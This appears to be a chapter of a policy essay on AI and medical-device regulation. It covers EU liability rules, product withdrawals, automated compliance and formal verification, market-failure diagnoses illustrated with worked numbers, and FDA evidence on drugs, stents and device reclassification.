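The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026, including software sold on its own. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and it can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. Harm includes medically recognized psychological injury, which matters for chatbots. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

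This raises expected liability, h. Suppose one user in 100,000 suffers a €200,000 injury each year. If only a quarter could prove carelessness, the expected cost would be €0.50 per user per year. If all of them could claim, it would be €2, compared with $2 for the invented software in the first section.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argues that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of an approval process, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The EU will have both liability and the high-risk duties. One reason to have both is that the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot use it. The overlap is harder to defend for physical harm, since a company that must pay for every injury already has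 a strong reason to test its product.

### What companies said when they withheld products

Critics of the Act often point to products that reached Europe late. The companies themselves mostly blamed other laws:

- **Apple Intelligence.** In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back this set of iPhone features, along with two others, because of the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms work with rivals' products. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025.
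- **Meta AI.** Meta postponed its assistant in Europe in June 2024, after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025.
- **Meta's multimodal Llama model.** In July 2024 Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The news site Axios reported that its concern was data protection law and not the AI Act.

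The high-risk duties could not have stopped these products, because the duties had not yet taken effect and general assistants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Meta also left the EU out of its 2024 face-matching tests until it had talked to regulators, but data protection law already set strict rules for biometric data.

Other withdrawals were not specific to Europe. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) reports that Google dropped an AI feature in Google Earth after a day and Meta dropped an Instagram photo tool after a week, both in the week before the marking duty began. Public anger is a more likely cause than the marking duty, which a company can meet without withdrawing anything.

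These examples all come from giant companies, which issue statements when they hold a product back. A small firm that abandons a hiring tool because of duties that take effect in 2027 makes no announcement. The main evidence about such firms comes from lobbyists. Castro (2025), in *Brussels Can’t Fix AI Adoption Without Fixing Its Regulations*, blames Europe's slow adoption of AI on a "stifling regulatory climate" that begins with the Act, and says that many businesses are waiting because they fear trouble with regulators. Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, so the claim needs independent support. The claim could still be partly right even though most uses of AI are not high-risk. A company that wrongly believes it will face a €400,000 bill may give up just as readily as one that will, and the Center's forecasts may have encouraged that belief.

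### Automated inspectors and mechanics

Much of the estimated cost is staff time, which software could reduce. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes two programs that would run throughout a system's life. The Inspector compares current information about the system with the law and passes the details of any violation to the Mechanic, which makes a repair and triggers another inspection. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no violations.

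For the essay software, the Inspector might report that a set of sample essays contains too many wrongly recorded grades to meet the Act's data rules. The Mechanic could not act on a bare verdict of "non-compliant", but with this report it would correct or remove the faulty essays, retrain the software and submit it again. The company could do this after every update, so the cost per update would fall the most.

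Marino and Lane's argument rests more on speed than on money. They expect AI systems to become so large and change so often that a human assessment would be out of date by the time it was finished. They also cite the disputed cost figures of 17 percent and €400,000, so both were still in use in January 2026.

The proposal is only a design, and it has unsolved problems. The worst error is to pass a system that breaks the law, because nobody then fixes it. Companies also use data and models from outside suppliers, and there is no settled way to verify a supplier's claims without seeing the data or models. A company that runs its own Inspector would benefit from a lenient one, so a regulator would still have to test it.

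Software would probably reduce the cost substantially but not eliminate it. If it did all 343 hours of office work in the 2021 estimate, the yearly cost per system would fall from €29,277 to €18,300, which is still 11 percent of the development cost. Most of the remaining cost is for a data scientist who spends half their time on human oversight, and automating that oversight would defeat its purpose.

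### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification, a stronger form of automation, replaces some testing with proof. Someone writes down exactly what a program must or must not do, then proves mathematically that it always complies. A simple, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Tests can only show that a program behaved correctly on the inputs somebody tried.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost everything. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. That would cost €1.28 million at the €64,000 a year the Commission's study assumes for a data scientist, more than seven times the cost of developing the study's average AI system. Language models can now write machine-checked proofs, which should make verification much cheaper.

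The seL4 proof shows that the whole program does what its specification says, but a company could prove something narrower, such as that its software cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The saving could apply to updates as well as first versions, because a model can try to revise a proof whenever the code changes.

For a high-risk system, such proofs would help most with security, where the study's estimate includes €5,000 a year for outside testing. They could also show that a stop button always works or that the software logs every decision. They cannot show that an essay grader is accurate or fair, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of the grade an essay deserves. The company would still have to compare the software's grades with good teachers' grades, using enough essays from each group of students to detect a difference.

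## Whether abandonment is a market failure

Automated paperwork and machine-checked proofs would save some products, but not all. The break-even condition leaves out users who gain more than they pay and outsiders whom the product harms, but whether society loses anything when a product disappears depends partly on both groups.

### Harm to outsiders, hidden quality and shared knowledge

A market failure occurs when voluntary exchange fails to achieve gains that would make some people better off and no one worse off. One cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing harmful activities by the amount of the harm, so that whoever profits from them also bears their full cost.

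Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that people can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. Suppose smoke from a factory costs the laundry next door $15,000 a year, and a filter costs $12,000. The laundry will pay for the filter if the law allows the smoke, and the factory will pay if the law forbids it. Bargaining fails when there are many victims or they do not know who is harming them, as when a camera scans the faces of passers-by.

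Hidden quality can also make a market fail. In 1970 George Akerlof showed that owners of good used cars will not sell them if buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. Suppose half the heart devices on sale are worth $1,000 to a patient and half are worth $200, but hospitals cannot tell which is which. They will pay at most the average, $600. If a good device costs $700 to make, its maker will abandon it. A compulsory test that only good devices pass would keep it on the market. Even if the test raised the cost of each device by $150, to $850, the maker could charge up to $1,000.

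A third kind of market failure arises because knowledge is a public good. One firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and the firm that produced it can rarely make the others pay. *Innovation Market Failures and the Design of New Climate Policy Instruments* (Armitage, Bakhtian and Jaffe, 2023) explains that private firms therefore innovate less than would be best for society. For example, when one company pays for a trial that shows a regulator how to test a new kind of device, every later maker benefits without sharing the cost.

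### When governments fail

Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1979 that governments, like markets, fail in predictable ways, and called this nonmarket failure. An agency has no profits to guide it, so it adopts goals of its own, such as a larger budget or fewer embarrassments. Its income does not depend on the value of its work, so it can continue after its costs exceed its benefits. Its rules can have unintended side effects, such as driving patients to unregulated substitutes. They can also give power to particular groups, as the FDA did when it required an anesthesia professional to stand by while clinics used Sedasys.

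A single rule is a regulatory failure if it costs society more than the harm it prevents, or more than another rule that gives the same protection. For example, a rule that costs $12 million and prevents $14 million of harm is worth having if there is no alternative, but it is a failure if a $5 million rule would prevent just as much harm.

### Four diagnoses

When a company drops a product because of a rule, there are four possible diagnoses:

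1. The product was not worth the harm it did, so dropping it is right.
2. The rule is sound, but the maker cannot collect enough of the benefit to pay for compliance.
3. The first firm has to pay for proof that its rivals can copy, so nobody wants to go first.
4. The rule costs more than the harm it prevents.

The table shows a hypothetical product that earns its maker $10 million a year, not counting the $12 million a rule costs the maker. The columns differ only in how much users gain beyond what they pay and how much the product harms other people.

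| $ million a year | Large gain, large harm | Small gain, large harm | Large gain, small harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Harm without the rule | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Total for society without the rule | 15 | −3 | 25 |
| Harm with the rule | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maker's profit with the rule | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total for society with the rule, if the maker stays | 17 | −1 | 16 |

In every column, the maker would lose $2 million a year under the rule, so it drops the product and the total falls to zero. We therefore cannot tell from its accounts which diagnosis is right.

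When the gain and the harm are both large, the rule is sound, and society loses $17 million a year when the product disappears. The maker would stay if it could collect a little over $2 million of the users' $20 million. It may be unable to raise its price because an insurer sets the fee or rivals sell something similar for less. A subsidy just above $2 million would also keep the product on sale.

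A Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it causes, would not keep the technology on the market. The maker would rather spend $12 million on safeguards and $1 million on tax than pay $15 million in tax. It would still lose $3 million and abandon the technology, because the tax does not compensate it for the good the technology does.

When a product does a little good and a lot of harm, its net effect is negative with or without the rule, so dropping it is right. A subsidy would only keep a harmful product on sale.

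In the case with a large gain and a small harm, the rule costs $12 million and prevents $3 million of harm. If the maker stayed, the net benefit to society would fall from $25 million to $16 million. Because the maker leaves, society loses all $25 million. A subsidy that kept the maker in the market would recover $16 million, but repealing the rule would recover the full $25 million.

Copying becomes a problem if the market is worth $16 million in profit instead of $10 million, and the $12 million pays for a trial whose results any rival can use. A firm with no rivals would make $4 million. If a rival uses the results and takes half the sales, the firm that paid loses $4 million and the rival makes $8 million, so each firm waits for the other to pay. If they split the cost, each makes $2 million.

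Choosing among the diagnoses requires estimating the users' gain and the harm. Economists have tried to estimate these mostly for drugs and medical devices.

### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962, American law required a drug company to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The FDA had at most 180 days to object. That year Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness and removed the time limit, partly in response to the birth defects that thalidomide had caused in Europe.

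In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced about 42 new kinds of drug a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 drug law, he fitted a formula to the years before it, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The formula predicted 41 a year. American companies had also introduced slightly more new drugs than British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

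Peltzman estimated that the rule cost patients far more by keeping good drugs from them than it saved them by keeping out useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

The formula behind the estimate relies on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law, and the formula attributes that drop to market conditions. The article also leaves out any injuries that the law prevented. Thalidomide might have made companies more cautious whatever the law, but British companies had at least as much reason for caution because the drug had been sold in Britain.

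Peltzman considered whether FDA certification was itself a public good. If it made doctors trust new drugs more, companies might have introduced more of them. The number fell instead, so any gain in trust was too small to offset the cost. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the article in the same journal. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 Cato Institute essay, describes policymakers as "exceedingly chilly" toward attempts to evaluate drug regulation.

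### The cost of going first

In a 2017 study of high-risk heart devices, the economist Ariel Stern found that the first device of a new type spent about seven months (34 percent) longer in FDA review than later ones. The delay uses up 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to sell without competition, according to *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, a Smith School of Business summary of her work, which implies that this time is only three to four years. Pioneers were 25 to 52 percent less likely to be short of money than the firms that followed them.

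The novelty of the technology explained little of the review delay. Reviews were shorter once the FDA had published guidance on how to test that type of device. The pioneer therefore goes through a longer review while the FDA learns how to test the device, and its rivals benefit from what the FDA learns. FDA fees also put the pioneer at a disadvantage, since its De Novo request costs nearly seven times as much as a follower's 510(k).

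The FDA could remove part of this disadvantage by publishing guidance before the first company applies. But officials who have not yet seen a real product may require the wrong tests.

### Stents in Europe and America

A coronary stent is a small tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. From 2004 to 2013, the FDA required makers to show that a new stent was safe and effective, while European notified bodies required them to show only that it was safe. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2018) used this difference to measure the value of requiring proof of effectiveness, with monthly data on stent prices and use at many hospitals in the US and Europe.

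European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a trial for 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA approved.

European hospitals also benefited from the American trials. While a stent was in a trial for the FDA, their use of it rose and became steadier. Neither happened with stents outside such trials, so doctors seem to have learned almost nothing about them from ordinary use. If the FDA had required no more testing than Europe did, Europeans would have been 6.4 percent worse off in the stent market.

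Grennan and Town built a model to find the best length for a trial. They estimate that European trials should have been at least 16 to 17 months longer, which would have raised total benefit by 3 to 7 percent, and that American requirements were about right. With no testing, the European market would have shrunk significantly, as Akerlof's theory predicts.

This is good evidence that requiring strict proof can be worthwhile, but it covers only one widely used device. In the model, the best trial is shorter when trials are expensive, and longer when existing products are good, because patients then lose less by waiting. The same reasoning supports requiring less proof for a rare device with no alternative. The study also leaves out inventions that companies never developed because they expected the trials to be too expensive.

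### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

A rule that is worth its cost when a technology is new can become too expensive once doctors and engineers understand the risks. The FDA can respond by moving a type of device into a lower risk class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares device types that the agency moved with similar types it did not.

Twelve types of medical device moved from Class III, which generally requires clinical evidence, to Class II, where a 510(k) is usually enough. Patents and new devices rose by 140 to 337 percent. New firms entered seven times as often, though from a rate of only one new firm per type every ten years. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their applications by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced firms.

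Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which put the average cost of meeting FDA requirements at $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one that needs premarket approval. The companies had reason to exaggerate, but even if they reported twice the true costs, the FDA's fees would be a small part of the total.

Serious injuries did not clearly increase after these moves, although Rogers' preferred estimate suggests hospitalizations may have. When devices moved from Class II to Class I, which has the lightest requirements, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent. Rogers attributes the fall to liability. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing they had complied with FDA rules, and they lost that defense when the rules no longer applied. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety the most. In 2015 the FDA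 deregulated devices whose makers had already lost the defense, and safety did not improve.

Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned the injury figures in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the paper. The FDA's injury database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened around that time. Differences in injuries before and after a move may therefore partly reflect changes in reporting. The results held under further checks in the 2025 version, such as dividing injuries by the number of procedures, which was possible for 15 of the types moved to Class I.

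Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose to move the ones that looked safest. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II makes it safer only once the type is about 30 years old, and that more than 80 percent of Class III types are older than that. The threshold comes from a straight line fitted to a small number of types, so it supports reviewing old classifications regularly better than it supports any particular age. The FDA took nearly ten years to move daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II.

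### Trials that outlast patents

An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file long before they can sell the drug. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) describes two trials of prostate cancer treatments. The trial for patients whose cancer had spread took three years, while the trial for patients with early cancer took 18 years because most of them lived for a long time. A company that filed its patent when the trial began would have 17 years of protected sales after the short trial and two after the long one. A private company paid for the short trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

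The same pattern appears in cancer research generally. From 1973 to 2011, researchers registered nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 for cancers that had not, and fewer than 500 for prevention.

Early cancers might be harder to study, so Budish and colleagues made two further comparisons. For some cancers, the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival, so a trial can be short even if patients live for many years. In those cancers, longer survival did not reduce the amount of research. The shortage of research on patients who live longer was also greater among privately funded trials than publicly funded ones. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials.

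The requirement for proof may be sound in these cases, but the patent leaves the company too little time to earn back the cost. Companies may also be too impatient for long projects, and Budish and colleagues could not tell which cause mattered more. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a November 2026 review, describes a model of the same problem for devices, in which three extra years of patent protection for high-risk devices would increase companies' effort to develop them for the EU by an estimated 13 percent or so. Nobody has tried this.

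### Doubts about the idea of market failure

Some critics reject the idea of market failure altogether. *The Failure of Market Failure* (Zerbe and McCurdy, 1999) argues that economists have long known the concept is flawed, yet policy analysts use it to decide where governments should intervene. The Cato Institute's *How Market Failure Arguments Lead to Misguided Policy* argues that people should compare a policy with realistic alternatives, not with an ideal that no market could reach. Critics also point out that every uncollected gain is a business opportunity. If a product would be worth $17 million a year to society, someone has a reason to find a way to collect the missing $2 million.

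These critics are right that remedies can fail too. Suppose 100 makers claim the $2 million subsidy, at a total cost of $200 million, but only ten would have stopped without it. If raising each dollar in taxes costs the economy an extra 30 cents, the subsidy wastes $60 million but saves ten products together worth $170 million. If it saved only three products, together worth $51 million, society would be better off without it.

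This is a reason to check the numbers, but it does not justify doing nothing. The four diagnoses compare an unregulated product, a regulated one, and no product, all of which could really happen, so they do not depend on an ideal market. Private solutions are also least likely where the people who would benefit are few or poor, or cannot tell a good product from a bad one.

### Rights that cannot be traded

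Others object to adding up gains and losses at all. Suppose a hiring tool brings employers $30 million a year and does $5 million of harm to applicants it rejects because of their race. The gains exceed the harm, but most people would say nobody should use the tool. Coglianese, a law professor who studies regulation, treats fairness and equity as reasons to regulate that are separate from market failure. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a benefit to other people does not normally justify violating them.

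On a rights-based view, a rule that protects a right can be justified even if it causes losses greater than the harm it prevents. A company that drops a product because it cannot stop the product from discriminating has therefore done what it should, however much users would have gained.

But the right not to be discriminated against does not determine how much testing is enough. A bias audit of 10,000 applicants can detect smaller disparities than an audit of 200, and it costs more. Until 2026, American lending law combined the two approaches by banning the use of race outright and applying a business-need test to unintended disparities. The objection is most convincing when discrimination is deliberate or when a maker knows its product discriminates and sells it anyway.

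It also leaves open who should pay for testing. If society wants both the product and the protection, it can share that cost with the maker.

### Comparing the remedies

A product that is not worth its harm needs no remedy. For the other diagnoses, the choice depends on why the maker stopped.

| Remedy | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | The maker collects too little of the benefit | Pays makers who would have stayed anyway |
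| Shared testing | Rivals can copy the proof | Firms and countries wait for others to pay |
| Staged approval | Proof takes too long | Later evidence may never arrive |
| Liability with insurance | Proof before sale costs more than it is worth | Victims may be unable to prove the cause |
| Regulatory markets | A cheaper method could give the same protection | Private regulators may be too lenient |

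The FDA's lower fees for small companies are already a minor subsidy. Paying for a trial is usually better than paying for a product, because the trial also shows whether the product deserves support. All six cancer-prevention technologies that the FDA had approved when Budish and colleagues wrote relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

Firms can share the cost of a trial, or the government can give the first firm a period without competition. In the $16 million market, a monopoly would leave the first firm $4 million, while sharing would leave each firm $2 million and give users a choice of suppliers. Countries face the same problem. Dubois's *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* describes medical innovation as a public good that crosses borders, which tempts each country to let others pay for it. Europe benefited in this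 way from American stent trials.

Under staged approval, a regulator allows limited sales after a short trial and wider sales as evidence accumulates, as the FDA's TEMPO pilot does for some digital devices. Venture capitalists similarly invest in start-ups in rounds, providing more money only after a company makes progress. Grennan and Town estimate that the total benefit from stents would rise by 15 to 18 percent in the best case, in which doctors learn as much after approval as they do from trials, at no extra cost. In practice, European doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which patients did well with which stent. Staged approval therefore works only if someone pays to collect the data and the regulator stops sales when a company fails to deliver it.

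Liability is a weak deterrent for a company with little money. Suppose a product brings users a small gain, earns the company $10 million in profit and does $15 million of harm. If the company could pay at most $8 million in damages, it would still keep $2 million, so it would go on selling. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to buy insurance. An insurer that expected to pay $15 million would charge at least that much, which is more than the company's profit, so the company would stop.

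Coglianese warns that insurance can also weaken liability, because a company that does not pay for its own accidents has less reason to prevent them. The insurer therefore has to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Liability works better for a device that breaks than for a hiring tool, since applicants rarely know why they were rejected.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate, and a private regulator might use machine learning to look for dangerous behavior in data from its customers' cars. Regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and one whose customers had too many accidents could lose its license. This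 competition might lower tuning costs directly, because a regulator that found a cheaper way to get the same result would win customers.

Europe's notified bodies already work partly like this, since device makers choose and pay them. But they check products against EU rules, and the government does not license them based on how many patients their customers' devices injure. In the breast implant scandal, a private inspector missed a fraud. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and they want governments to check the results. Both had ties to companies that such regulators might oversee, Hadfield to OpenAI and Clark to Anthropic.

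Their proposal also needs enough customers to support several regulators. An industry with two or three companies could not support that many, and neither could the market for a rare medical device with a single maker. Accident rates would also be of little use for such a device, because so few patients receive it.
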